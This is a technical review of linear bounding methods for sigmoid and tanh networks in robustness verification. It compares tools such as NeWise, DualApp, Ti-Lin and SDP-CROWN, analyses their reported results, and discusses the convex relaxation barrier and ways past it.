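Zhang and colleagues use "provably tightest" in the title of their 2022 paper, and Chevalier and colleagues claim "the tightest relaxation" in theirs, but the two groups prove different results.

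Zhang and colleagues use the phrase to refer to the certified bound in two special cases. The first is the endpoint-exact rule on networks with non-negative weights, where the lines follow directly from the intervals. The second is a network with a single hidden layer, where concavity guarantees that a search has found the best lines if it converges, but not that it will converge within a preset number of rounds.

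Chevalier and colleagues use "tightest" to describe bounds on a single neuron. With the right slope ranges and the chord's own offset, their family contains every undominated line for the sigmoid, so no tighter line exists outside it. But the family also contains lines that give poor certified bounds. The corresponding family for tanh includes both the midpoint tangent, which gives a bound of −0.042 in the small network, and the tangent that gives 0.218. The search determines which of them the verifier uses.

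Kern and colleagues make a weaker claim. For each slope, shifting gives the lowest valid upper line or the highest valid lower line, and their lemmas show that the slopes they exclude are dominated. When the verifier must replace the function with a piecewise linear enclosure, the shifted line is the tightest of its slope only with respect to that enclosure. Lyu and colleagues proved theorems about how given lines compare, which do not guarantee that the result of FROWN's search is optimal.

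For a deep network with mixed weights, therefore, none of these methods can determine whether its final lines are the best available. Restarting from different slopes can find a better local maximum, but proving that no better lines exist would require an upper limit on the bound that any lines could achieve.

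## What the measurements show on ordinary networks

Most trained networks have several hidden layers and weights of both signs. No theorem ranks crossing lines for such networks, so researchers have to test which fixed rule gives the larger certified radius. Zhang and colleagues ran the main comparison in 2022, and the tests of two other tools, DualApp and Ti-Lin, cover the same rules.

### Twenty pre-trained networks

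Zhang and colleagues averaged the certified radius over 100 random images for each of 20 public sigmoid networks, 11 convolutional and 9 fully connected. VeriNet's area rule gave the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert's parallel tangent on the other 7. RobustVerifier gave the smallest on all 20.

The printed averages for VeriNet and DeepCert never differ by more than 0.0004, which is under 1 percent on every convolutional network. If each of the 20 networks were decided by a fair coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur about a quarter of the time. A later table in the same paper gives percentages for the same networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 of each test set. There, VeriNet is ahead on 10 networks and DeepCert on 8, with two ties. These results are no evidence that either rule is better. Close results are expected because the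 two rules give the same lines on many intervals and nearly the same lines on most others.

The endpoint-exact rule, NeWise, gives clearly different radii. The table shows eight of the 20 networks:

| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | NeWise | NeWise against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers, 2 filters | 0.0579 | 0.0580 | 0.0607 | +4.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0590 | 0.0588 | 0.0624 | +5.7% |
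| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.1191 | +35.0% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 3 layers, 2 filters | 0.0312 | 0.0312 | 0.0314 | +0.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 × 200 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.0080 | −12.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | 0.0057 | −6.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 × 500 | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0685 | −12.0% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 | −10.6% |

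NeWise certified a larger average radius than both rivals on all 11 convolutional networks and a smaller one on all 9 fully connected networks. Its lead on the convolutional networks was at most 5.8 percent, except on the network with eight layers, where its average radius was 74 percent above RobustVerifier's. The paper's introduction reports an improvement of up to 122.22 percent for convolutional networks, but this figure comes from the same eight-layer network and again refers to the standard deviation.

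Even the 35 percent lead is uncertain. Wu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same network, and their averages for DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier match the table's to four decimals. But they report 0.0956 for NeWise instead of 0.1191, which would reduce its lead to 8 percent.

### Does the architecture decide?

Zhang and colleagues offer one possible reason for the split. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and they think this makes the network more likely to be monotone. The endpoint-exact rule is optimal for monotone networks.

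Sharing weights in a convolutional layer does not give them all the same sign. A filter that detects edges has both positive and negative entries, and the layer applies the same filter at every position. Sharing does reduce the number of independent weights, but a layer of five 3×3 filters on a greyscale image still has 45, far too many to all have the same sign by chance.

But the endpoint-exact rule can win without full monotonicity. Let $t$ measure how far the worst input moves a neuron from the midpoint of its interval towards the end where its endpoint-exact line has no error, as a fraction of half the interval's length. In a monotone network, $t = 1$ for every neuron. If the curve is close to a parabola on the interval, the gap below a tangent grows with the square of the distance from the tangent point. The gap is then proportional to $t^2$ for the midpoint tangent and to $(1-t)^2$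 for the endpoint tangent. Across many neurons with similar weights and curvature, the endpoint tangents lose less in total when

$$\text{mean of } (1-t)^2 \;<\; \text{mean of } t^2, \qquad\text{that is, when the mean of } t \text{ exceeds } \tfrac12.$$

This is only an approximation, because changing the lines can also change the worst input, but it suggests a direct test. A verifier already computes the worst input, so one could record $t$ for every neuron and check whether the average is higher in convolutional networks. To isolate weight sharing, one could train the same architecture with separate weights at each position and see whether NeWise still does better.

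Existing results suggest that architecture isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also ran the fixed rules on 16 tanh and arctan networks, 10 of them convolutional. NeWise certified a smaller radius than VeriNet on every one, by 17 to 20 percent on the convolutional networks and 25 to 29 percent on the fully connected ones. Yet NeWise led on some of the same convolutional architectures when they used sigmoid. An exception in the other direction is a fully connected sigmoid network for MNIST with six layers of 200 neurons, on which NeWise beat VeriNet by 3 percent and DeepCert by 16 percent.

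Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* that the activation function matters. The sigmoid's values are never negative, which they believe pushes the trained weights towards being non-negative.

The shape of the curve cannot explain the difference between sigmoid and tanh, because

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\!\big(\tfrac z2\big).$$

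Halving the weights into and out of each hidden neuron and adjusting the biases turns any sigmoid network into an equivalent tanh network. All three fixed rules carry over exactly, so each certifies the same radius for both versions. The ranking of the rules can differ between sigmoid and tanh networks only because training gives the networks different weights and biases.

This makes the suggestion plausible. In training, the update to a weight is proportional to the value that passes through it, so if all the values entering a neuron are positive, a single training image pushes all of that neuron's incoming weights in the same direction. But Xiao and colleagues do not report how many weights in their networks are negative, although these would be easy to count.

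### Intervals that stay narrower

When Zhang and colleagues tracked the intervals of VeriNet and DeepCert through two sigmoid networks, the rule with the larger radius also had mostly shorter intervals. If $[l,u]$ is VeriNet's interval for a neuron and $[l',u']$ is DeepCert's, they plotted

$$\frac{(u-l)-(u'-l')}{u'-l'}$$

for every neuron, layer by layer. Negative values mean that VeriNet's interval is shorter. On the network where DeepCert did better, the values rose above zero from layer to layer, so looseness builds up with depth.

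They also plotted the relative change in each limit, $(l-l')/l'$ and $(u-u')/u'$, and took a positive value of the first to mean that $l$ is higher than $l'$. This holds only if $l'$ is positive. If DeepCert's lower limit $l'$ is −1 and VeriNet's lower limit $l$ is −1.1, the ratio is +0.1 although VeriNet's limit is worse. The interval lengths are therefore better evidence.

When weights have mixed signs, endpoint-exact lines can still give the next layer wider intervals than minimal-area lines, as they did for $2h_1 - h_2$ in the small sigmoid network. Tracking NeWise's own intervals on the fully connected networks, where it was outperformed, would have tested its rule more directly.

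### Lines guided by sampled intervals

Wu and colleagues blame the intervals themselves, so their tool, DualApp, puts its tangent points at the ends of a shorter range, which it finds by sampling or by a gradient step.

Every line must still be valid on the whole proved interval, so the limiting tangent that DualApp falls back on has to start from an endpoint of that interval. For the upper line, the paper's formulas use the left endpoint of the sampled interval instead, which must be a misprint. If the proved interval of a sigmoid neuron is $[-2,2]$ and the sampled one is $[-1,1]$, the printed upper line has height 0.033 at −2, which is below the sigmoid's value of 0.119.

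The largest gain in the abstract, 71.22 percent, is over RobustVerifier on a convolutional Fashion MNIST network with eight layers. NeWise certified a larger radius than DualApp on that network, 0.1455 against 0.1412. A fairer measure is the gain over the best of the four competing rules on each network. Across the 17 sigmoid networks in the main comparison, the median of this gain is 2.1 percent:

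| Sigmoid network | Best competing rule | DualApp's gain over it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 6 layers | NeWise | 3.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | NeWise | 19.4% |
| Fashion MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | NeWise | −3.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 × 100 | VeriNet | 2.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected, 1 × 50 | VeriNet | 1.6% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected, 3 × 700 | DeepCert | 0.2% |

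Except on the two eight-layer convolutional networks, the gain is between 0.2 and 4.2 percent. The 19.4 percent gain depends on the disputed NeWise figure. With the radius Zhang and colleagues published, DualApp would be 4 percent behind. On the tanh and arctan networks, its gain over the best competitor is at most 3.3 percent.

DualApp's main advantage is its consistency across network types. Its radius is close to NeWise's or better on the convolutional sigmoid networks and at least as good as VeriNet's on the fully connected ones, so a user doesn't need to know in advance which fixed rule suits the network.

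Better estimates of the true range probably don't explain DualApp's larger certified radii. The clearest case is the network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, where all the proved intervals are exact and there is no overestimate to correct. If DualApp had used the true ends, it would have drawn the same lines as NeWise and certified the same radius, but its radius was 10 percent larger. The sampled range must have been shorter than the true one, which moved the tangent points towards the midpoint.

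For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose a neuron receives 784 pixels with weights of similar size, and the verifier perturbs each pixel at random. The largest pre-activation among 1,000 samples is then about 7 percent of the way from the midpoint of the true interval to its upper end, so DualApp's lines for such a neuron are almost tangents at the midpoint.

The gradient-based version of DualApp gives similar evidence. It moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises or lowers a neuron's pre-activation. In the first layer, a step of $\varepsilon$ reaches the true end of the neuron's range, and a step of $0.45\varepsilon$ goes 45 percent of the way from the midpoint. Wu and colleagues found the largest certified radius at about $0.45\varepsilon$, although the full step should do best in the first layer if accurate ranges were what mattered. The simplest interpretation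 is that, on average, the worst input puts neurons between the midpoint and the end, and that lines work best when their tangent points lie there too.

The gradient-based version certified larger radii than the sampling version on all 16 sigmoid networks in a separate test, but it was slower. The sampling version's radii grew with the number of samples and levelled off at around 1,000 samples.

### A tangent at the unperturbed value

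Ti-Lin, the tool of Xiao and colleagues, runs the network once on the original input $x_0$ and uses each neuron's pre-activation $m$ to choose its bounding lines. If $m \geq 0$, the upper line is the tangent at $m$, unless that tangent would cut the curve. In that case, Ti-Lin uses the limiting tangent, or the chord when the chord is the only undominated upper line. The lower line is the chord if it is a valid bound and the limiting tangent otherwise. If $m < 0$, the rules for the upper and lower lines are swapped.

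In every case this rule selects the valid line closest to the curve at $m$. It is the minimal-area rule with the interval's midpoint replaced by the neuron's value at $x_0$. These two points are the same in the first hidden layer, so Ti-Lin and VeriNet produce the same lines there. The lines differ only in later layers, where the proved interval may extend further on one side of $m$ than on the other. If the average pre-activation over small perturbations is close to $m$, Ti-Lin's line also has nearly the smallest average error.

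Xiao and colleagues tested Ti-Lin on 35 convolutional networks with sigmoid, tanh or arctan activation, using 10 images per network and three ways of measuring a perturbation. (They call the minimal-area lines "neuron-wise tightest", a name that Zhang and colleagues reserve for endpoint-exact lines.) Ti-Lin beat both VeriNet and DeepCert in most comparisons, but it never beat the better of the two by more than 1.7 percent. Its larger gains over VeriNet alone, up to about 20 percent, all come from MNIST networks with six layers, where VeriNet falls far behind DeepCert. VeriNet and DeepCert are within about 1 percent of each other on the networks with five and seven layers, so the gap seems more likely to come from a fault in the six-layer runs than from a real weakness of the area rule.

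The differences from NeWise are much larger, and they depend on how one measures the perturbation. The table gives Ti-Lin's gain in average radius when the limit applies to each pixel separately (the usual box), to the Euclidean length of the change, or to the sum of the absolute changes:

| Network | Each pixel | Euclidean length | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid, 4 layers | −2.9% | 11.8% | 16.1% |
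| MNIST, tanh, 4 layers | 12.1% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 7 layers | −8.1% | 4.3% | 9.8% |
| MNIST, tanh, 7 layers | 18.6% | 30.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR10, sigmoid, 7 layers | −4.2% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR10, tanh, 7 layers | 1.3% | 20.1% | 37.5% |

For the usual box, NeWise did better on 6 of the 9 sigmoid networks, and Ti-Lin did better on all 26 tanh and arctan networks. With the other two measures, Ti-Lin did better on every network. The headline gain of 63.70 percent comes from a tanh network under the third measure.

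On 34 of the 35 networks, Ti-Lin's gain increases from left to right across these columns. The position of the neurons at the worst input can explain this increase, while the weights and architecture cannot, because they are the same in every column. When the limit applies to the sum of the changes, the worst input for a linear bound changes a single pixel. Most neurons in a first convolutional layer do not take that pixel as input and stay exactly at their midpoints, where the endpoint-exact line has a large error and the minimal-area line has a small one.

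The gains over VeriNet are small, and ten images are weak evidence for differences of around 1 percent. The printed algorithm also compares separate limits on the two outputs, and the ranking of lines can reverse when the verifier directly bounds the difference between the outputs.

### Separating the line from the interval

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, a study of ReLU networks, distinguishes two sources of looseness. "Geometric loss" arises because the verifier draws its lines for a set of pre-activations larger than the set the network can produce. "Functional loss" arises because the lines do not give the best possible bound even over that larger set.

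Suppose the verifier lets every neuron in a layer of S-shaped activations vary independently over its own interval. Then $\sum_i c_i\,\sigma(z_i)$ is smallest when each neuron with a positive coefficient is at $l_i$ and each with a negative coefficient is at $u_i$. The endpoint-exact lines have no error at those points, so they have no functional loss. Yet they lost to the area rule by 7 to 12 percent on the fully connected networks. The reason must be that the neurons cannot all reach those endpoints together. This happens even when every interval is exact, so shorter intervals alone would not remove it.

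To measure the two effects separately, one could first give every rule the same intervals, for example the shortest that any of them proved, and vary only the lines for the final bound, then keep those lines fixed and vary the intervals. Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues report no such test. In all their comparisons on deep networks, each rule computes its own intervals, so a difference in radius combines both effects. The same is true of the most recent comparison of fixed lines, in which Kern and colleagues tested the starting lines of SLiR and α-CROWN in 2026.

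The network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons comes closest to testing the lines alone, because every rule has the same exact intervals there. Wu and colleagues report average radii of 0.0328 for NeWise, 0.0351 for DeepCert, 0.0356 for VeriNet and 0.0362 for DualApp. NeWise is 8 percent below VeriNet, compared with 10 percent on a Fashion MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. Judging from this single network, most of the gap between the two rules comes directly from the lines rather than from looseness that builds up through the intervals. Intervals can still matter more than lines when the intervals are loose enough. On many of the smaller random networks, α-sig, which optimises the slopes but takes its intervals from interval propagation, gave looser bounds than α-CROWN.

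## What no choice of lines can achieve

Even the best lines for a network can leave its certified bound below the true minimum. For $f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$, the best upper line for the second neuron gives a bound of 0.218, while the true minimum is 0.3. "Tightest" means tightest within a class of relaxations. The class considered so far uses one straight line above each neuron's curve and one below, and its limit can be computed.

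### The convex hull of one activation

The convex hull of an activation on $[l,u]$ is the smallest convex set that contains its graph. It consists of the points $(z,h)$ with

$$\check H(z) \;\leq\; h \;\leq\; \hat H(z), \qquad l \leq z \leq u,$$

where $\check H$ is the lower hull and $\hat H$ the upper hull. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) derives this set for the sigmoid. On a wide interval around the inflection point, two straight segments and two stretches of the curve enclose it.

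The region between any two valid lines contains the hull, so replacing each pair of lines by the hull can only tighten the relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used the hull relaxation as the reference point for a family of verifiers. Their "optimal layer-wise convex relaxation" is the optimisation problem that Lyu and colleagues compared with backsubstitution, except that each neuron's pair $(z_i, h_i)$ must lie in its own hull instead of between two lines. We call this problem the hull program.

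No lines drawn on the same intervals as the hulls can give a higher bound than the hull program's minimum. Backsubstitution uses only inequalities that hold everywhere in the hulls, so its result cannot exceed the objective at any feasible point of the program.

### Why single lines reach the hull's bound

The hull follows the curve much more closely than two lines can, so one might expect the program to give a better bound than the best lines. It doesn't, because a verifier can fit its lines to the one bound it needs. With one hidden layer, the best certified bound is

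$$\max_{m}\; \min_{x \,\in\, \text{box}} \Big[\, d + \sum_i c_i\,\big(m_i z_i(x) + b_i(m_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $m$ ranges over the undominated slopes. The bracket is linear in $x$ and concave in $m$, and both range over closed, bounded convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. Each slope is then chosen for a known $x$, and the best line is the one that touches the hull at $z_i(x)$. The expression becomes

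$$\min_{x \,\in\, \text{box}} \Big[\, d + \sum_{c_i \geq 0} c_i\,\check H_i(z_i(x)) + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i\,\hat H_i(z_i(x)) \Big],$$

which is the minimum of the hull program. In the tanh network this is the minimum of $1.523x - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$, which is 0.218 at $x \approx 0.267$, exactly the bound from the best line.

For deeper networks, the same exchange works one layer at a time from the output backwards. Each exchange fixes one slope per neuron and leaves a linear objective for the layer before. The result needs four conditions:

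- The lines and the hulls use the same fixed intervals.
- The hulls have bounded slopes, as they do for sigmoid, tanh and arctan.
- Each activation depends on its own pre-activation only.
- The intervals are no tighter than the hull program itself could prove. Intervals from backsubstitution or interval propagation on the same earlier intervals satisfy this.

If another method has supplied a tighter interval, the program can use the limit $z_i \geq l_i$ as a separate constraint, which may not be possible with undominated lines.

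Salman and colleagues derive the barrier using Lagrange multipliers, which penalize violations of each constraint. They prove that the hull program has the same optimal value as its dual, the problem of choosing the best multipliers. They also prove that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has this value, so verifiers that use this dual cannot get a tighter bound than the hull program. The result covers sigmoid and tanh.

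The dual also clarifies the search for good slopes. Let $\Lambda_i$ be the coefficient that backsubstitution has collected for neuron $i$, and let $\mu_i = \Lambda_i m_i$. The neuron's offset then contributes

$$\Lambda_i\, b_i(m_i) \;=\; \min_{z \,\in\, [l_i,u_i]} \big(\Lambda_i\,\sigma(z) - \mu_i z\big),$$

a minimum of functions that are linear in $\Lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$. Each $\Lambda_i$ is itself linear in the $\mu$ of the next layer, so for fixed intervals the certified bound is concave in the $\mu_i$ at any depth, although it is not concave in the slopes. Under the four conditions, a local maximum over the slopes can therefore fall short of the best bound only if some $\Lambda_i$ is zero there. This probably explains why Chevalier and colleagues, who kept their intervals fixed, saw smooth convergence to what looked like a global maximum.

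The hull program can also show when a search for better lines is finished. In the tanh network, the values $x = 0.267$, $h_1 = 0.203$ and $h_2 = 0.488$ satisfy all the program's constraints and give an objective of 0.218, so a verifier that has reached a bound of 0.218 can stop searching.

### The gap measured in 2019

Verifiers usually recompute the intervals too, but this doesn't remove the limit. A smaller interval gives a smaller hull, so the strongest form of recomputation solves the hull program for both endpoints of every neuron's interval before bounding the output. Salman and colleagues did this for ReLU networks, where the program is linear, and it took more than 22 CPU-years.

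They measured the robust error, the share of test images that are misclassified or can be made so by an allowed perturbation. A gradient-based attack gives a lower limit on this share, and a verifier gives an upper limit. The table shows MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Hull program | Fixed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
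| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, the best possible lines would have removed about ten percentage points of error, but at least 17 more points, caused by the relaxation itself, would have remained. The third network was trained to have a good relaxed bound, and the hull program's bound for it is close to the true value.

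The certified radii show a similar pattern. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the radii from the relaxations were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation the attack found. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest perturbation.

These figures cover only ReLU networks, and they are dated because leading verifiers now combine lines with techniques that get past the barrier. They still show that by 2019 better lines alone could not have closed the gap for ordinary networks.

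### Each neuron is relaxed on its own

Every point in a convex hull is a weighted average of points on the curve. At the hull program's solution for the tanh network, the first neuron's value, $h_1 = 0.203$, lies on the chord and is the average of $\tanh(0)$ and $\tanh(1)$ with weights 0.733 and 0.267. The second neuron's value, $h_2 = 0.488$, is $\tanh(2x)$ at $x = 0.267$. The first value thus comes from a mixture of the inputs 0 and 1, and the second from the single input 0.267, which is the mean of that mixture.

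No single mixture of inputs produces both values. With the first neuron's mixture, the second neuron's average output would be 0.257 and the objective would be 0.449. An average of true values of $f$ can never fall below 0.3, so the bound of 0.218 is possible only because the mixture can differ from one hull to the other.

A single constraint on both neurons removes the error. Since

$$\tanh(2x) = \frac{2\tanh(x)}{1+\tanh^2(x)} \;\leq\; 2\tanh(x) \quad \text{for } x \geq 0,$$

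the verifier may add $h_2 \leq 2h_1$. The pair $(0.203, 0.488)$ violates it, and $f = 2h_1 - h_2 + 0.3 \geq 0.3$ follows at once. No constraint on one neuron's input and output can express this relation.

### Constraints on several neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* defines a multi-neuron bound as a linear inequality in several activations and their pre-activations, such as $h_2 \leq 2h_1$. Such inequalities are hard to find quickly. *PRIMA* (2021) computes constraints for groups of three neurons. For tanh and sigmoid, an exact convex hull algorithm can take minutes per group, while PRIMA's approximation takes about 10 milliseconds. According to Kern and colleagues, a 2025 method by Ma and colleagues also constructs convex hulls for multi-neuron constraints, but it doesn't support optimising the slopes.

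Joint constraints can pass the barrier in principle, but they do not guarantee a better bound in practice than well-chosen lines for single neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* compares verifiers on eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, with 100 images each. DeepPoly, which uses fixed lines, verified 252 of the 800 cases, and PRIMA, which uses joint constraints, verified 444. α-β-CROWN, with optimised lines but no splitting, verified 553 and was ahead of PRIMA on every network.

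The partial multi-neuron method first bounds the network with single-neuron lines. It then uses a heuristic to select a few neurons where these lines seem too loose, and adds joint constraints only for those neurons. It also keeps the original bounds, so the result is never looser than they are. The verifier Marabou solved 49 percent more robustness queries on MNIST networks with this method than without it.

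A tighter relaxation can also treat a single neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* does this for ReLU, and its fast propagation algorithm outperforms the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

The two-neuron sigmoid network $f = 7\,\sigma(x_1 - x_2) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ shows why it helps to take a neuron's hull over both inputs instead of over its pre-activation. The best lines give a lower bound of 0.307, but the true minimum is 0.334, at the corner $(-1,1)$. The pre-activation $x_1 + x_2$ is 0 there, and the sigmoid's upper hull at 0 has height 0.527, a weighted average of the sigmoid's values at −2 and 0.917. The hull of $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$ over both inputs has the exact height, 0.5, at that corner, because a corner of the box is not an average of any other inputs. Using this hull with the best lower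 line for $\sigma(x_1 - x_2)$ gives a bound of 0.334.

### Splitting intervals

Branch-and-bound gets past the barrier by splitting a neuron's interval at some point $p$ and bounding the network separately for $[l,p]$ and $[p,u]$. The activation has a smaller convex hull on each part, and the property holds if both certified bounds are positive. A ReLU split at zero is exactly linear on both parts, but an S-shaped curve only gets closer to linear with each split, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times.

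The best lines before a split need not be the best after it, even at a neuron whose own interval stays the same. In the tanh network, all the loss comes from the chord under the first neuron. Split that neuron's interval $[0,1]$ at 0.5, restrict $x$ to match, and draw a new chord for each half. The second neuron can keep any of its upper lines on $[0,2]$:

| Tangent point for $\tanh(2x)$ | Bound for $x \in [0, 0.5]$ | Bound for $x \in [0.5, 1]$ |
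|---|---|---|
| 0.534 (best before the split) | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| 0.283 | 0.286 | −0.039 |
| 1 | −0.042 | 0.463 |

Splitting does not improve the bound if both halves keep the line that was best before the split. Choosing a new line for each half raises the overall bound to 0.286. In the upper half, the best line is the midpoint tangent, which failed to prove the property on the whole box. A verifier that splits should therefore optimise the slopes again for each part.

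GenBaB, the system that the branch-and-bound paper introduces, extends splitting to general activation functions. It needs to choose a point to split at and a neuron to split. For the point, it minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over the two halves,

$$\int_l^p \big(\overline h_1(z) - \underline h_1(z)\big)\,dz + \int_p^u \big(\overline h_2(z) - \underline h_2(z)\big)\,dz,$$

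and stores the answers in a lookup table before verification. For the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$, splitting at 0 reduces the area from 0.22 to 0.16. For the neuron, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound, using linear bounds saved from the first pass.

To save time, it updates only the split neuron's interval. It also passes the split to the bound computation as a constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier. This helps because the new limit is tighter than any limit the relaxation could give, so using lines alone might not take full advantage of it.

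GenBaB was tested on six sigmoid and tanh networks for CIFAR10, using 600 cases that CROWN's fixed lines could not verify. Optimised lines without splitting proved 157 of them, and the full method proved 255. A simpler version, which split at midpoints and used a cruder estimate to choose the neuron, proved 180. Replacing that estimate with a direct estimate of the final bound raised this to 251, and also choosing the split point by area added only 4. Area was also a poor guide to the final bound when choosing lines.

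### When the input region is not a box

The barrier applies to lines that must hold on a product of intervals, one per neuron. If the true set of pre-activations is smaller, a verifier can use lines that would be invalid on the full product. The difference can be large when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, so the inputs form a ball.

Suppose that $n$ ReLU neurons have pre-activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero. Each ranges over $[-\rho,\rho]$, where the only undominated upper line is the chord $\tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12\rho$. Adding the chords gives

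$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) \;\leq\; \tfrac12 \sum_i x_i + \tfrac12\, n\rho.$$

This is the best offset for that slope on the box, because every neuron can be at $\rho$ at once. They cannot all be at $\rho$ in the ball, where the sum of the $|x_i|$ is at most $\sqrt n\,\rho$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \tfrac12 x_i = \tfrac12|x_i|$, an offset of $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\rho$ is enough there. With 100 neurons and $\rho = 1$, the offset falls from 50 to 5, and the upper bound on the sum of the ReLUs falls from 55 to 10, which is the true maximum.

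Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, generalised this correction. Their method takes the slopes $g$ of a lower bound on $c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from ordinary bound propagation and replaces the offset with one that only has to hold on the ball. For a ball around zero, the two offsets are

$$\text{box: } -\rho \sum_i |\varphi_i|, \qquad \text{ball: } -\rho\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \varphi_i^2}, \qquad \varphi_i = \min(c_i - g_i,\; g_i,\; 0).$$

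The first can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large as the second in magnitude. For other centres, the formula has one extra parameter per layer to optimise. The formula comes from full semidefinite programming, a slower technique that needs on the order of $n^2$ parameters per layer.

On a CIFAR10 network with about 65,000 ReLU neurons, α-CROWN proved robustness to Euclidean perturbations for 2.5 percent of images. Even a crude bound, the product of each layer's largest stretching factor, reached 47.5 percent, and SDP-CROWN reached 63.5 percent. Optimising the slopes could not help α-CROWN much, because every line had to hold on a box far larger than the ball of allowed perturbations.

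A weight matrix stretches and rotates a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be much wider in the directions where the true one is narrow. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* keeps the tilted shape by describing the pre-activations as the image of the previous layer's region under the weights. It also optimises the slopes for the new region, whereas SDP-CROWN inherits them from the interval relaxation. The paper gives an example where a line with the inherited slope cannot be lowered even though the region has shrunk.

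Tilted regions also matter for ordinary input boxes. In the two-neuron sigmoid network, the pre-activations $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ fill the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \leq 2$, which has half the area of the square $[-2,2]^2$. If the best lines keep their slopes, 0.204 for the first neuron and 0.105 for the second, but their joint offset only has to hold on the diamond, the certified bound rises from 0.307 to 0.333, almost the true minimum of 0.334.

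The affine-image method improved verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percent over earlier methods on five MNIST and CIFAR10 networks under Euclidean perturbations. These networks were trained without limits on how sharply they respond to changes in the input, and SDP-CROWN's aligned ellipsoids become too loose for such networks. With branch-and-bound added, the gains were 27 to 63.5 percent. All these networks use ReLU, so the gain for sigmoid-like activations has not yet been measured.
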